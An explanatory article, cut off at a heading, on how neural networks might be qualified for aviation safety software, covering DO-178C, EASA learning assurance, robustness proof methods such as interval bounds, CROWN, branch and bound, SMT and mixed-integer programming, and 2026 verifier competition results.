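# Robustness proofs and explainability methods as evidence for qualifying neural networks in safety-related systems

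## Why can a neural network not be qualified like other safety software?

Safety-related software is software whose failure can injure or kill people, such as the programs that control an aircraft's flight surfaces, a train's brakes or an infusion pump. Regulators approve it on evidence that it does what its requirements state and nothing else. Aviation's procedure for producing that evidence, refined over four decades, assumes that a person wrote the program, but a neural network's behaviour comes from training on data. Robustness proofs and explainability methods might supply part of the missing evidence. Robustness proofs establish mathematically that a network's output stays within limits when its input changes, and explainability methods show what an output depends on.

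*Certification* is an authority's approval of a whole product, such as an aircraft. In *qualification*, a developer uses evidence to show an assessor that a component is fit for a stated safety-related use. *Certification of embedded systems based on Machine Learning* (Vidot, Gabreau and colleagues, 2021) uses "qualification" only for the "item", a single piece of software or hardware inside a larger system. A neural network on board an aircraft is part of such an item.

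### Networks, and one example

A neural network is a function built from layers of simple units called neurons. Each neuron multiplies each output of the previous layer by a weight, adds up the products and a constant called the bias, and passes the sum z through an activation function. The most common activation function is the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, which returns max(0, z), so negative sums become zero and positive sums stay the same. A layer of ReLU neurons computes h′ = ReLU(Wh + b), where h holds the previous layer's outputs, W the weights and b the biases.

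Developers do not set a neural network's weights by hand. In supervised learning, they collect inputs with correct answers, and a loss function measures how far off the network's answers are. An optimisation procedure, gradient descent, then adjusts the weights in small steps to reduce the loss. Pei, Cao and colleagues (2017) observed in *DeepXplore*, an early study of how to test such systems, that developers influence the resulting rules only indirectly, through the data and the architecture, and mostly do not know what the rules are. In the cases aviation regulators have considered first, training ends before approval and the weights then stay frozen.

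The Airborne Collision Avoidance System X (ACAS X), for example, tracks nearby aircraft and issues advisories to avoid them. Its designers compute the best advisory for every situation in advance and store the results in a table. *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (Christensen, Stefani and colleagues, 2026) puts the table for horizontal manoeuvres at over 2 gigabytes, even after a reduction by a factor of about 180, while a current flight management computer has only 512 megabytes of memory. A neural network trained to reproduce the table needs far less space.

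A simplified open-source version, HCAS, takes seven inputs: the distance to the intruder, its bearing, its relative heading, the speeds of both aircraft, the time to closest approach and the previous advisory. It scores five advisories (clear of conflict, weak left, weak right, strong left, strong right) and issues the one with the highest score. A wrong choice could turn the aircraft towards the intruder. In Christensen and colleagues' comparison, the networks that suited the job best were small, with three to five hidden layers of roughly 50 to 100 neurons each. Even so, connecting two layers of 50 neurons takes 2,500 weights.

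### How conventional airborne software is assured

The standard for airborne software is DO-178C. Its first edition appeared in 1982, and authorities recognised the current one in 2013. The standard sorts software into design assurance levels (DALs) by the worst effect that faulty behaviour could have on the aircraft (Holloway and Graydon, 2018, *Explicate '78*). Level A is for software that could contribute to a catastrophic failure, B to a hazardous one, C to a major one and D to a minor one. Level E software has no effect on safety, and no objectives apply to it.

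Qualifying conventional safety software relies mainly on three activities. The first is traceability. The developer refines system requirements into software requirements and then into code, and records links in both directions at each step, so that every line of code can be traced to a requirement. The second is requirements-based testing, in which the developer derives test cases from the requirements rather than from the code. For a requirement that the system shall alert the crew when an intruder is within a certain distance and closing, the developer tests distances on each side of that limit, with the intruder closing and not closing.

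The third is structural coverage. After the requirements-based tests have passed, the developer checks which parts of the code they exercised. Statement coverage requires every statement to have run, and is mandatory from Level C upwards according to Electronic Design's *DO-178C Enhances Safety-Critical Avionics Software Development*. Level B adds decision coverage, which requires every branch to have gone both ways. Level A adds modified condition/decision coverage (MC/DC), which requires each condition inside a decision to have changed the outcome on its own. For "within the distance AND closing", three tests suffice: both true, only the first true, and only the second true. Other industries rely on the same measure, and NASA's software engineering handbook lists automotive and nuclear standards beside the aviation one.

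Coverage finds code that the requirements do not account for, but it does not measure whether the code is right. Suppose a programmer left in a branch that runs only when an input equals one particular number. No requirement mentions the branch, so no requirements-based test triggers it, and the coverage report shows a gap. The developer can then add a test, add a missing requirement or delete the code. *DO-178C Guidance*, published by the testing-tool vendor Rapita Systems, describes how test results, trace links and coverage data together show that all the functionality in the code traces back to requirements, which is the "nothing else" half of the regulator's demand.

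Even for ordinary software, DO-178C gives confidence only that the code matches its requirements. System-level analysis has to establish whether meeting those requirements keeps the aircraft safe, and US applicants can follow the FAA's *System Design and Analysis* (2024) for this. Holloway and Graydon reconstructed the argument that DO-178C leaves implicit and found that it depends on the system requirements and a separate safety process, both of which come from outside the standard.

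### Where the procedure loses its force

The first problem is traceability. The code that runs a network is a short loop of multiplications and additions, which traces easily to a requirement to multiply and add. But the weights determine the network's behaviour, and no single weight implements a requirement such as "turn away from an intruder on the right". Cofer (2023), in *Next Steps for Trustworthy Machine Learning*, a presentation from the avionics manufacturer Collins Aerospace, calls the traceability objectives irrelevant because neither layers, neurons and weights nor individual lines of code represent design choices that anyone could trace to a specific requirement.

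The requirements are often incomplete as well. Vidot and colleagues give the example of detecting runways in camera images. Nobody can describe every way a runway may look in every weather and light, so developers collect images, up to millions of them, and hope the data will complete the specification. Collision avoidance is unusual because the original table gives the right answer at each of its grid points.

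Requirements-based tests are still possible for a neural network, but each one provides less evidence. Testers of ordinary code assume that inputs which follow the same path through the program produce similar behavior, so one test can stand for many. *DeepXplore* gives a counterexample for neural networks, in which a driving network correctly steered left for one image of a road but steered right, into the guard rail, for a slightly darker version of the same image. Without this assumption, a test provides evidence about little beyond its own input. Testing 100 values for each of the six continuous HCAS inputs, with five possible previous advisories, would require five trillion encounters and still leave the points in between untested.

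Structural coverage works least well for neural networks. Pei and colleagues found that in most of the networks they tried, a single random input executed 100 per cent of the code. The same input activated fewer than 10 per cent of the neurons, so they proposed measuring *neuron coverage* instead, the share of neurons whose output exceeds a threshold for at least one test. However, *Towards Improved Testing For Deep Learning* (2019) cites experiments in which 25 random inputs came close to full neuron coverage. It also reports that two inputs were enough for LeNet-1, a small network that reads handwritten digits, because most of its neurons fire for most inputs. Wrong behaviour still appeared after coverage had reached 100 per cent. *Software Testing for Machine Learning* (2022) describes a similar result by Sun, Huang and Kroening, who showed that it is easy to find a test suite with full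 neuron coverage for a network that can still be fooled by trivial adversarial examples, which are inputs altered slightly to cause an error.

Each neuron in a ReLU network is either active or at zero, and the network computes a different linear function for each combination of active neurons. Five layers of 50 neurons allow up to 2²⁵⁰ combinations, although many of them can never occur. Neuron coverage measures only whether each neuron was active at least once. Researchers have proposed finer measures, including a variant of MC/DC that tests how neurons in one layer affect those in the next. *An Overview of Structural Coverage Metrics for Testing Neural Networks* (Usman, Sun and colleagues, 2022) presents a tool that computes six of them. Finer measures make full coverage harder to reach, but they still don't serve the original purpose of coverage, because none of them compares the network's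 structure with a requirement.

A missing case is harder to find in a neural network than in conventional software. If a programmer forgets the case of an intruder overtaking from behind, a reviewer may notice a requirement without code, or code without a requirement. If the training data lack that case, the network has no corresponding gap, because every neuron still computes and the network still outputs an advisory. Cofer lists this problem and a second one, that coverage cannot detect *unintended behaviour*. This is operation contrary to the intended function, which training may have introduced without anyone knowing.

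These difficulties don't rule out neural networks at the lower levels. Cofer notes that the standard treats Level D software much like a black box. Tests show that the software meets its requirements, and almost nothing depends on its internals. Christensen and colleagues cite work that fitted machine learning into conventional assurance up to Level C for selected functions, including a runway-sign classifier. Qualification gets harder as the level rises, and the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) will not initially accept trained components at Levels A and B.

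### What EASA puts in place of the missing steps

EASA's concept paper on machine learning (Issue 02, March 2024) addresses this problem with *learning assurance*, a set of planned activities that give adequate confidence that developers have found and corrected the errors in a learning process, so that the component meets its requirements and generalises well enough. Much of the assurance work shifts from the code to the data.

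The *operational design domain* (ODD) provides the boundary that data need. It is the set of conditions in which the component should work, expressed as operating parameters with their ranges, distributions and dependencies on each other. For HCAS, it would cover distances, angles and times. The open-source version fixes both aircraft at 200 feet per second, so an encounter with a faster intruder lies outside the ODD, and evidence gathered within the ODD does not apply to it.

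An ODD can also be wrong because it leaves out a parameter. EASA calls an input a *novelty* if it satisfies every listed parameter but would fall outside the domain if one more were listed. A snow-covered runway would be a novelty for a detector whose ODD lists daylight and rain but not snow. How to choose the right parameters is still partly an open question. *Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation* (2026) finds that EASA gives only limited guidance on deriving the ODD from system-level assumptions and tracing it to the network.

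The activities themselves follow a W-shaped process, which EASA and the Swiss company Daedalean first described in 2020. Engineers usually draw conventional development as a V, with requirements descending on the left to code at the bottom and verification climbing on the right. The W has two low points, one for training and one for implementation. Cima, Cluzeau and colleagues (2024), in *Concepts of Design Assurance for Neural Networks (CoDANN) II*, go through the steps, which for collision avoidance would run roughly as follows:

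1. Engineers allocate requirements to the network and prepare separate datasets for training, validation and testing, here drawn from the advisory table.
2. They fix the candidate architectures, the performance measures and the training environment, and then train.
3. They evaluate the resulting *trained model* on test data that played no part in training, and pass its failure cases to the safety assessment.
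4. They convert it into the *inference model*, the version that runs on the aircraft's hardware.
5. They verify that version for accuracy, execution time and memory use.
6. They check independently that the data were right for the requirements and that everyone used them correctly, and return to ordinary system verification.

The difference between the two models matters for every result about neural networks, because a property that holds for the trained model may no longer hold after conversion to other hardware and number formats. Even if it does, the safety of the aircraft still depends on the system around the network, just as it depends on the system around conventional software.

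### Generalisation, stability and robustness

Three properties recur in EASA's objectives. *Generalisation* is the ability to perform well on data that were not used in training but come from the same distribution. A collision avoidance network generalises if it gives good advisories for ordinary encounters that lie between its training points.

*Stability* of a model means that small changes to the input cause only small changes to the output. EASA writes it as a condition on inputs x and x′:

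‖x′ − x‖ < δ ⇒ ‖f(x′) − f(x)‖ < ε

Here f is the network, the double bars measure the size of a difference, and δ and ε are positive tolerances that the formula does not fix. A developer might base δ on the distance sensor's error and ε on how far the scores may safely drift. Even if no score changes by more than ε, the advisory is certain to stay the same only when the best score leads the next by more than 2ε. EASA also discusses the stability of the *learning algorithm*, a separate property that concerns whether small changes to the training data produce much the same model.

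EASA defines *robustness* as the ability to maintain performance under all foreseeable conditions. For a trained component, it divides robustness into generalisation and robustness in adverse conditions, which include edge and corner cases, data from another distribution and adversarial inputs. Usage varies even among people who work with EASA's scheme. Cofer associates adversarial inputs with stability and uses *robustness* for inputs near the boundary of the ODD, by analogy with the abnormal-input tests of DO-178C.

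EASA and the international standards bodies ISO and IEC define robustness differently, according to *MLEAP*, a research project for EASA by Galibert, Belkacem and colleagues. EASA uses "stability" for regular inputs and "robustness" for adverse ones, whereas ISO/IEC standards call both "robustness", on the grounds that performance should hold in any condition. A supplier who reports a "robustness" result in the ISO/IEC sense may therefore have shown what EASA would call stability, so an assessor has to check which inputs the result covers.

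From here on, *stability* and *robustness* have EASA's meanings. Most proofs address a narrower property, *local robustness*. A network is locally robust at a given input if every input within a set distance of it produces the same decision, or an output that differs by no more than a set tolerance. Local robustness is close to EASA's stability, and a "robustness proof" is a proof of local robustness.

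Robustness proofs address a weakness of testing. Even five trillion sampled encounters leave gaps, while a proof covers every point in a specified region. For a single HCAS encounter, a proof might establish that the advisory remains "strong left" for every distance and bearing within the sensors' error. Explanations address the loss of traceability from requirements to code. Vidot and colleagues note that conventional software does not need them, because requirements and trace links already account for each line. For a network, an explanation could show an assessor whether "strong left" rested on the intruder's position or mainly on the previous advisory.

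## What does a robustness proof state, and how is it computed?

A robustness proof shows that one network with fixed weights has a given property for every input in an exactly described set. A program called a *verifier* either proves the property, finds a *counterexample* (an input in the set for which the property fails), or stops without an answer.

### Local robustness in symbols

Take a network that gives a score fᵢ(x) to each possible decision i and chooses the decision with the highest score. Let c be its decision at the input x. The network is locally robust at x, for a radius ε, if

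for all x′ with ‖x′ − x‖ ≤ ε: argmaxᵢ fᵢ(x′) = c

where argmax means the decision with the highest score. Verification papers write ε for the distance between inputs, which EASA's stability formula calls δ.

Most proofs measure distance by the largest change in any one input feature (the ℓ∞ norm). The inputs within ε of x then form a box in which each feature can vary independently by up to ε. Sensors differ in accuracy, so an engineer would normally give each feature its own range. For an HCAS encounter, the box might let distance vary by ±50 feet and bearing by ±1 degree, and keep the previous advisory fixed.

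This definition requires only that the network's decision throughout the box match its own decision at x. *When to Trust AI* (Kwiatkowska and Zhang, 2023) uses a stricter definition, in which the decision throughout the box must match the correct label of x. The two definitions differ when the network is wrong at x. A network that wrongly outputs "clear of conflict" for an encounter and for every input in the box around it is locally robust there under the first definition but not the second. An assessor who receives a proof of the first kind therefore also needs evidence that the decision at x is correct.

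The largest ε for which the network's decision stays the same is the *maximal safe radius* at x. A proof for ε = 0.1 shows that this radius is at least 0.1, and a counterexample at distance 0.3 shows that it is less than 0.3. These two results don't determine where the radius lies within that range.

Verifiers rarely work with the argmax directly. They use the *margin* between the chosen decision and each rival j, which is mⱼ(x′) = f_c(x′) − fⱼ(x′). The decision is certain to remain c if

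min over x′ in the box, and over all j ≠ c, of mⱼ(x′) > 0

*Over-Approximating Neural Networks for Verification, Robustness, and Explainability* (Durand, 2025) gives the example of scores 2.0, 1.5 and 0.5, where the top class leads the other two by margins of 0.5 and 1.5. HCAS has five advisories, so each encounter has four margins to check.

Bounding the margins is better than bounding the scores one by one, because scores often rise and fall together. Suppose "strong left" scores between 3 and 6 across the box and "weak left" between 2 and 5. These ranges overlap, so they can't prove that "strong left" always scores higher, even if it is exactly one point ahead at every input. Verifiers avoid this problem by adding the subtraction of one score from the other to the network as one more linear layer and bounding its output.

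### Tolerances, monotonicity and general requirements

Some networks output a quantity rather than a decision. Collins Aerospace, for example, has published networks that estimate the remaining useful life of an aircraft component from a series of sensor readings. For such a network, the counterpart of local robustness is an output tolerance τ:

for all x′ with ‖x′ − x‖ ≤ ε: |f(x′) − f(x)| ≤ τ

*Robustness Verification* (Ducoffe, 2024), a presentation on networks that replace a slower calculation, uses a more general version with a lower limit l(x) and an upper limit u(x), which need not be equally far from f(x). The verifier searches the box for the largest value of either f(x′) − u(x) or l(x) − f(x′). If that value is zero or less, the output stays within its limits throughout the box.

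*Monotonicity* means that an output moves in only one direction as an input grows. A network is monotonically increasing in feature k if raising that feature, with all others unchanged, never lowers the output:

for all x and x′ with x′ₖ ≥ xₖ and x′ᵢ = xᵢ for every other i: f(x′) ≥ f(x)

The last inequality is reversed for a decreasing relationship. For instance, an engineer may know that more wear can't lengthen a bearing's life, without knowing exactly how long the bearing will last at a given level of wear. *Certification of avionic software based on machine learning* (2024) identifies monotonicity in some of the inputs as a case where future regulations may require formal verification.

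Monotonicity can be local or global. In the local version, x is a fixed test point, so f(x) is a known number and only x′ varies. In the global version, both x and x′ vary, and the verifier has to reason about two copies of the network at once. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) explain in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* that the older version of VNN-LIB, the standard language for verification queries, could not express properties that apply one network several times. The new version can, and the 2026 competition included global-style queries for ACAS Xu, a collision avoidance system for unmanned aircraft.

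All these properties are instances of one form:

for all x: if x satisfies P, then f(x) satisfies Q

In local robustness, P describes the box around x and Q requires every margin to be positive. P can also be defined without a reference input. The Collins networks come with "if-then" properties, which require the estimated life to fall in an expected range whenever the sensor readings fall in certain ranges. For HCAS, P could describe every encounter with a close intruder on the right, and Q could exclude the advisory "strong right". Properties like these resemble ordinary software requirements much more closely than local robustness does, because an engineer can write them before anyone has trained a network.

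Verifiers search for a violation, an input that satisfies P but whose output breaks Q. Many tools therefore report "sat" (satisfiable) when a violation exists and "unsat" when none does, so "unsat" means the property holds. ONNX, the usual file format for exchanging networks, doesn't formally define what its operations mean. *VNN-LIB 2.0* (2026) therefore gives queries a precise meaning that doesn't depend on ONNX, so that different verifiers can check the same property.

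### Interval bounds

A network with one input and two ReLU neurons is enough to show how the main methods work:

a = ReLU(x), b = ReLU(x + 0.5), y = 0.6 + a − b

Suppose a network takes a scaled sensor reading x and outputs y, the margin between the chosen decision and the only alternative. We want to prove that y is positive for every x between −1 and 1, which is local robustness at x = 0 with ε = 1. The output is 0.6 up to x = −0.5, falls linearly to 0.1 at x = 0, and stays at 0.1 for larger x. The property is therefore true, and a good method should be able to prove it without plotting the output.

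*Interval bound propagation* carries a lower and an upper limit for every value through the network, one layer at a time. To find the lowest possible sum at a neuron, the verifier takes the lower limit of each incoming value whose weight is positive and the upper limit of each whose weight is negative. For the highest possible sum it makes the opposite choices. If m holds the midpoints of the incoming intervals and r their half-widths, the sums of a layer with weights W and biases b₀ lie between

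Wm + b₀ − |W|r and Wm + b₀ + |W|r

where |W| is the weight matrix without its minus signs. ReLU never falls as its input rises, so applying it to both limits gives the limits for the next layer. According to Durand, the whole calculation costs only about as much as one additional run of the network.

In the example, x lies between −1 and 1, so a lies between 0 and 1. The sum x + 0.5 lies between −0.5 and 1.5, so b lies between 0 and 1.5. The lowest value these limits allow for the output is

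y ≥ 0.6 + 0 − 1.5 = −0.9

This bound is correct, but it does not establish the sign of y. It combines a = 0, which requires x to be zero or less, with b = 1.5, which requires x = 1, and no input satisfies both conditions. Intervals record the range of each value but not that both values depend on the same x. The simplest example is x − x. If x lies between 0 and 1, interval arithmetic puts the difference between −1 and 1, although it is always zero.

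The error usually grows with depth, because each layer's limits are computed from the already widened limits of the layer before. Marzari, Cicalese and Farinelli (2025), in *Probabilistically Tightened Linear Relaxation-based Perturbation Analysis for Neural Network Verification*, give an example with two inputs and two hidden layers of two neurons each. Interval bounds on its output run from −56 to 32, while the true range is −33 to about 19.

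### Linear relaxation

*Linear relaxation* bounds each neuron with straight lines instead of constants, which preserves the connection between values. Two research groups developed the best-known version at about the same time, as CROWN and DeepPoly. *The Luna Bound Propagator for Formal Analysis of Neural Networks* (LeCates and Wu, 2026) treats the two analyses as equivalent.

The verifier starts with a lower limit l and an upper limit u for the sum z that enters each ReLU. If l is zero or more, the neuron is active throughout the box and ReLU(z) = z. If u is zero or less, the neuron is inactive and its output is zero. Both cases are exact. A neuron is *unstable* if l is negative and u is positive, and only then does the verifier need an approximation:

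αz ≤ ReLU(z) ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l), for any α from 0 to 1

The upper line joins the points on the ReLU curve at z = l and z = u. The lower line passes through the origin with slope α.

The verifier next works backwards from the output, replacing each neuron with one of its lines. For a lower bound on y, it uses the lower line if the neuron's coefficient in the expression is positive and the upper line if it is negative. This leaves a linear expression in the inputs alone, whose minimum over the box is its value at the centre minus ε times the sum of the absolute values of its coefficients.

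Both neurons in the example are unstable. The output contains +a, so the verifier uses a ≥ αx. It also contains −b, and the limits of b's sum are −0.5 and 1.5, so

b ≤ 1.5(x + 0.5 + 0.5)/2 = 0.75x + 0.75

Substituting both lines gives

y ≥ 0.6 + αx − 0.75x − 0.75 = −0.15 + (α − 0.75)x

The lowest value of the right-hand side for x between −1 and 1 is −0.15 − |α − 0.75|. With α = 0.75, the terms in x cancel and the bound is −0.15, much tighter than the −0.9 from interval bounds.

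The result depends heavily on α. CROWN and DeepPoly choose it by a fixed rule that keeps the area between the two lines small. The rule sets α to 0 if u is no larger than −l, and to 1 otherwise. For neuron a the limits are −1 and 1, so α is 0 and the bound falls back to −0.9. α-CROWN, a refinement, adjusts the slopes by gradient steps to raise the bound, and here it would move α towards 0.75. Every α from 0 to 1 gives a valid lower line, so a poor choice cannot lead to a false proof, but it can prevent the method from proving a true property.

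Even with the best slope, the bound is −0.15, which is below zero. This isn't a counterexample, because the bound is calculated at x = 0 with b = 0.75, which the upper line allows, but the real value of b there is 0.5. Running the network at x = 0 gives y = 0.1.

Several verifiers represent the same kind of information as sets. A *zonotope* describes each value as a constant plus multiples of shared variables, each of which ranges from −1 to 1, so values that depend on the same input remain linked. The usual zonotope method encloses an unstable ReLU between two parallel lines. In the example, this fixes the lower slope for a at 0.5 and gives a bound of −0.4. A *star set* also puts linear constraints on the shared variables, which makes it more precise but requires more computation.

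### Splitting into cases

All the looseness in a linear relaxation comes from unstable neurons. A verifier can remove this looseness by considering the two sides of a ReLU separately. In the example, one split on the sign of x is enough.

If x ≥ 0, then a = x. The sum x + 0.5 lies between 0.5 and 1.5, so b is active as well and equals x + 0.5. Therefore

y = 0.6 + x − (x + 0.5) = 0.1

If x ≤ 0, then a = 0. Neuron b is still unstable, since its sum lies between −0.5 and 0.5, but its output cannot exceed 0.5. Therefore

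y ≥ 0.6 + 0 − 0.5 = 0.1

Every x between −1 and 1 falls under at least one of the two cases, so y is at least 0.1 everywhere in that range, which proves the property.

The case x ≥ 0 works only because the two x terms cancel. Interval bounds would still give −0.9 there, because they would again combine a = 0 with b = 1.5. A verifier that used only intervals could complete the proof by splitting the input range into smaller pieces. Its bound for a piece of width w on the positive side is 0.1 − w, so repeated halving would succeed at a width of 1/16. The proof would then need 17 pieces instead of two, with 16 on the positive side and one on the negative.

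*Branch and bound* turns this reasoning into a general procedure. The verifier first computes a quick-to-compute bound for the whole box, usually by linear relaxation. If the bound is positive, the property is proved. Otherwise, the verifier splits the problem in two and bounds each part, and it keeps splitting the unproved parts until it has proved them all or found an actual input that violates the property.

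The split can divide an input range or separate a neuron's active and inactive cases. Splitting input ranges suits networks with few inputs, such as those for collision avoidance. Durand developed a rule for choosing which input to split first, based on the coefficients that linear relaxation has already produced. For networks with many inputs, splitting on neurons works better, but a condition such as "this neuron in layer four is active" does not correspond to a box of inputs. β-CROWN handles such conditions by adding them to the linear bound with multipliers β, which it optimises together with the slopes.

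*Satisfiability modulo theories* (SMT) treats the same cases as a problem in logic. An SMT solver looks for values that satisfy a list of conditions, or shows that there are none. It proves that y is positive by showing that no x between −1 and 1 gives y ≤ 0. Reluplex, an influential solver from 2017, extends the simplex algorithm, the standard method for solving systems of linear inequalities. Its trial values can temporarily violate the ReLU rule. In the example it might try x = 0, a = 0 and b = 0.75, which gives y = −0.15 but contradicts b = ReLU(0.5). The solver then tries to repair the contradiction. According to Kwiatkowska and Zhang, it splits a neuron into two cases only when repeated repairs have failed. This avoids many cases that a systematic search would have to visit.

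*Mixed-integer programming* writes the choice between the two sides of a ReLU as a variable δ that can only be 0 or 1. For an unstable neuron with sum z, limits l and u, and output h, the conditions are

h ≥ 0, h ≥ z, h ≤ uδ, h ≤ z − l(1 − δ)

With δ = 1 the constraints force h to equal z, and with δ = 0 they force h to be zero. The encoding is exact, so a general-purpose optimiser can minimise y over all inputs and all choices of δ. The example needs two such variables, and the minimum is 0.1. This minimum also gives the margin by which the property holds, which a yes-or-no answer would not. Stable neurons need no δ, so computing good bounds first can reduce the number of variables. In Kwiatkowska and Zhang's worked example, a network with four hidden neurons needs only three of these variables, because the bounds show that one neuron is stable.

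All three approaches are hard to scale because each unstable neuron can double the number of cases. EASA and Collins Aerospace's *Formal Methods use for Learning Assurance (ForMuLA)* (2023) also names scalability as a challenge for robustness assessment.

Other methods work backwards from the acceptable outputs to the set of inputs that produce them, called the *preimage*. Computing the preimage exactly takes as much computation as the other exact methods, but a verifier can compute a smaller set that provably lies inside it. If a property fails somewhere in the box, the verifier can still use this smaller set to prove that the property holds in, say, 95 per cent of the box's volume, and to identify that part. This percentage is not the probability that the property will hold in operation, because the remaining 5 per cent of the volume could contain the most common encounters.

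### The main tools

Most current verifiers combine several of these techniques. They differ mainly in how they compute bounds and search the remaining cases. The table follows the developers' descriptions in Ladner and colleagues, together with *Marabou 2.0* (2024) and LeCates and Wu.

| Tool | How it computes bounds | How it resolves the remaining cases |
|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | Linear relaxation with optimised slopes | Branch and bound; mixed-integer programming for smaller networks |
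| NeuralSAT | Linear relaxation | SMT-style search that learns from each dead end which combinations to rule out |
| Marabou | Bound propagation and simplex | SMT-style case splits |
| PyRAT | Zonotopes | Branch and bound on inputs for small networks, on neurons for larger ones |
| CORA | Zonotopes | Splits inputs and neurons together |
| NNV, and its Python successor n2v | Star sets, with zonotopes as a cheaper option | Exact star-set analysis |
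| nnenum | Star sets at several levels of precision | Exact analysis of ReLU networks |
| Vibecheck | Zonotopes, star sets and linear relaxation | Branch and bound; mixed-integer programming |
| Luna | Intervals and linear relaxation | None; it supplies bounds to other verifiers |

α,β-CROWN won the 2026 competition. Vibecheck came second, and its developers built it in two months with Claude Code, Anthropic's AI coding tool.

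### What each answer is worth to an assessor

A verifier is *sound* if it never reports a false property as proved. It is *complete* if, given enough time, it always proves the property or finds a counterexample. Interval bounds and linear relaxation are sound but incomplete. In the example, both gave correct bounds but failed to prove a true property. SMT, mixed-integer programming and branch and bound on neurons are sound and complete for ReLU networks.

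For ordinary programs, no fully automatic method can be both sound and complete for every property of interest. Verification of a ReLU network can be both because the network has a fixed number of neurons, each linear on either side of zero, so there are finitely many cases to check. There may still be far too many to check in practice.

Even if a method is sound, a program that implements it can be unsound because of coding errors or rounding. *Neural Network Verification with Proof Production* (2022) therefore extended Marabou to produce a certificate that a separate program can check.

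Some tools also report weaker results in the language of proof. SobolBox, another competition entry, samples the box, searches for extreme outputs and reports "unsat" if the range it has found contains no violation. Its developer describes these results as high-confidence but unsound, because the search may have missed the worst point. For large networks, NNV and n2v offer a statistical mode that gives only probabilistic guarantees. An assessor therefore needs to know which method and settings produced an "unsat".

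A counterexample is much easier to check than a proof, because anyone can run the network on that input and look at the output. Its significance for safety is less obvious, because the box lets every feature vary independently and may therefore contain combinations that cannot occur in flight, such as a distance and a time to closest approach that contradict each other. If the input is possible and lies inside the operational design domain, the developer has found a real fault.

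An incomplete verifier returns "unknown" when its lower bound is negative and it has found no violation, as with the −0.15 above. A "timeout" means that the search reached its time limit with cases still unresolved. Neither result is evidence that the property holds or fails, or that the network came close to passing.

In the 2026 competition, an entry called SuperSimple attempted 186 ACAS Xu queries. It looks for counterexamples by following gradients and then tries linear relaxation, without splitting. It proved 54 queries, found counterexamples for 38 and left 94 open. Three stronger tools settled all 186, with 139 properties true and 47 false, so 85 of SuperSimple's open queries were true and nine were false. A supplier who had used only SuperSimple could have truthfully reported "no counterexample found" for all 94, including the nine where one existed.

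A useful verification report therefore gives separate counts of proofs, counterexamples and open cases, with the time limit for each query. For an open case, the developer can allow more time, divide the box or try another verifier. Shrinking ε may also produce a proof, but the proven property is weaker, and the smaller box may no longer cover the sensor error that the original ε represented.

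## How large a network can be verified, and can training help?

The number of parameters (weights and biases) in a network is a poor guide to whether a verifier will finish. The largest network in the 2026 competition, an image classifier called VGGNet-16, has 138 million parameters, and α,β-CROWN proved all 18 properties that the organisers set for it. The same tool did not resolve 77 of 200 queries on two vision transformers, a different type of image network, with only about 70,000 parameters each.

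### Why exact verification is hard

Each unstable neuron has two cases, so 20 of them allow about a million combinations and 50 allow about 10¹⁵. A better algorithm is unlikely to remove this growth altogether, because verification is NP-complete for ReLU networks. *Lipschitz Thinking* (Brau, Piras and colleagues, 2026) credits the proof of NP-completeness to Katz and colleagues, who developed Reluplex. A solution to an NP-complete problem, such as a counterexample here, is easy to check, but no known method finds one quickly in every case.

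One of the competition's benchmarks turns logic puzzles into networks, which shows why verification is difficult. Each input stands for a statement, with 1 for true and 0 for false. The condition "A or B or not C" can become the neuron ReLU(C − A − B), which equals 1 if the condition is false and 0 if it is true. The sum of all such neurons is zero only when every condition holds, and further neurons rule out inputs strictly between 0 and 1. A counterexample then exists exactly when the puzzle has a solution, so a verifier that could verify or refute properties of every ReLU network quickly would also solve every such puzzle quickly.

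NP-completeness describes the worst case, and many real queries are far easier. Four tools settled all 100 of the competition's puzzles, which had up to 100 statements. Fixing a few neurons often tightens the bound enough to prove the rest of a branch, so a search can stop early on most branches. *Mining Verdict Boundaries for Neural Network Verification* (Ren, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports tree sizes of 163 to 2,535 subproblems for α,β-CROWN's searches on five image networks.

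### What the 2026 competition settled

The organisers ran every tool on cloud machines of equal cost, most with one graphics processor. The main track had 24 benchmarks with 467 networks and 3,373 queries. According to Ladner and colleagues, α,β-CROWN settled 3,164 of the queries (94 per cent), with 1,982 proofs and 1,182 counterexamples. Vibecheck settled 3,108 and PyRAT 2,679. SuperSimple, which never splits a problem into cases, settled 1,551 (46 per cent).

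The table gives α,β-CROWN's results on nine of the benchmarks. It shows the average time limit where limits varied or the benchmark's description doesn't give one.

| Benchmark | Parameters | Inputs | Time limit per query | Proved | Counterexample | Open |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu (collision avoidance) | 13,000 | 5 | 116 s | 139 | 47 | 0 |
| safeNLP (sentence classification) | 4,000 | 30 | 20 s | 418 | 662 | 0 |
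| Collins (remaining useful life) | 60,000–262,000 | 400–800 | about 350 s | 45 | 17 | 0 |
| TLL (synthetic networks) | 17,000–67 million | 2 | about 600 s | 20 | 12 | 0 |
| Vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | 3,072 | 100 s | 123 | 0 | 77 |
| CIFAR-100 (photographs, 100 classes) | 2.5–3.8 million | 3,072 | 100 s | 127 | 33 | 40 |
| TinyImageNet (photographs, 200 classes) | 3.6 million | 9,408 | 100 s | 139 | 38 | 23 |
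| Traffic signs | 0.9–1.7 million | 2,700–12,000 | 480 s | 0 | 36 | 9 |
| VGGNet-16 (photographs) | 138 million | up to 150,528 | about 1,200 s | 18 | 0 | 0 |

A tool can settle a query by finding a counterexample, which shows that the network lacks the property. No tool proved any traffic-sign property. In a second track, four tools found counterexamples for all 50 queries about whether ACAS Xu networks are monotonic.

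The overall 94 per cent also depends on the choice of queries. Almost a third come from safeNLP, and the best tools settled each of those within 20 seconds. The CIFAR-100 benchmark leaves out images that plain linear relaxation can verify, so its 80 per cent probably understates the share for ordinary test images. Neither figure is the probability that a verifier will settle a new component's requirements.

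On the vision transformer benchmark, a tool called ACT reported proofs for all 200 queries, against 123 for α,β-CROWN. These results need particular care because the benchmark's designers removed almost every query with a known counterexample, and they warn that the benchmark may therefore fail to expose an unsound tool. Elsewhere in the main track, ACT received ten penalties for wrong answers or missing counterexamples.

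Agreement between two verifiers is weaker evidence if they share code. LeCates and Wu note that α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT both compute their bounds with the same library, auto_LiRPA. An error in that library could affect both, so an assessor who wants an independent check should ask for a verifier that doesn't use it.

### What makes a query hard

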